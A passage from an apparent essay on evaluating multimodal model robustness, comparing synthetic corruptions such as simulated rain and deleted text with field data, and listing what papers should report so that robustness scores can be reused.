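Testing the two models with deleted texts correctly predicts which one copes better with OCR errors, but not by how much. OCR errors harm MOMENTA about as much as deleting 40% of the texts. They harm the other network slightly more than deleting every text, so no single missing rate reproduces the OCR result for both models. However, that network's 1.1-point difference between OCR text and no text may be noise, and two models are too few to establish how well one test predicts the other.

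The clean data can be unnatural as well. Choi and colleagues point out that Hateful Memes combines text from online memes with stock photographs, so it may not match the memes people post. Good results on Hateful Memes should carry over less reliably to a social network than good results on memes collected there, such as those in HarMeme.

The best defence of synthetic tests is that they isolate causes. Clips filmed in rain may also be darker or show different activities, so if a model does worse on them, the rain may not be the reason. Adding rain to a copy of a dry clip changes only the rain, so any change in the model's answer must come from it. Researchers can also increase the severity step by step, or damage the sound and picture separately, which they can rarely do with recordings from the field.

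An engineer who wants to know whether a model relies too much on its microphone should run a controlled test. But a test with simulated rain doesn't show how often real rain will cause errors, or which of two models will do better outdoors. Those questions need field data, though a modest amount can be enough. About 400 labelled clips from the place of use give an accuracy to within 5 percentage points, and running both models on the same clips usually narrows the uncertainty about their difference. I would trust a synthetic ranking for choosing a model only after it had matched a field ranking across a fair number of models.

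### What makes a robustness figure reusable

For another researcher to reuse a robustness score, the paper should report:

- the identifiers of the test examples, the list of classes and the exact definition of the metric;
- the clean score, the guessing level and the unimodal baselines on those same examples;
- the damaged files, or the code and seeds that produce them, with the norm, budget, input scaling and number of steps for an attack;
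- which kinds of damage the model met in training, which split the researchers used for tuning, and how many settings they tried for each method;
- the pretrained weights, their training data where known, and the result of a search for overlap with the test set;
- the mean and spread over several training runs, and whether the deletions changed between runs;
- which baseline scores the researchers measured and which they copied, with the originally published score beside any rerun;
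- each model's answer to every test example, clean and damaged, so that others can make paired comparisons.
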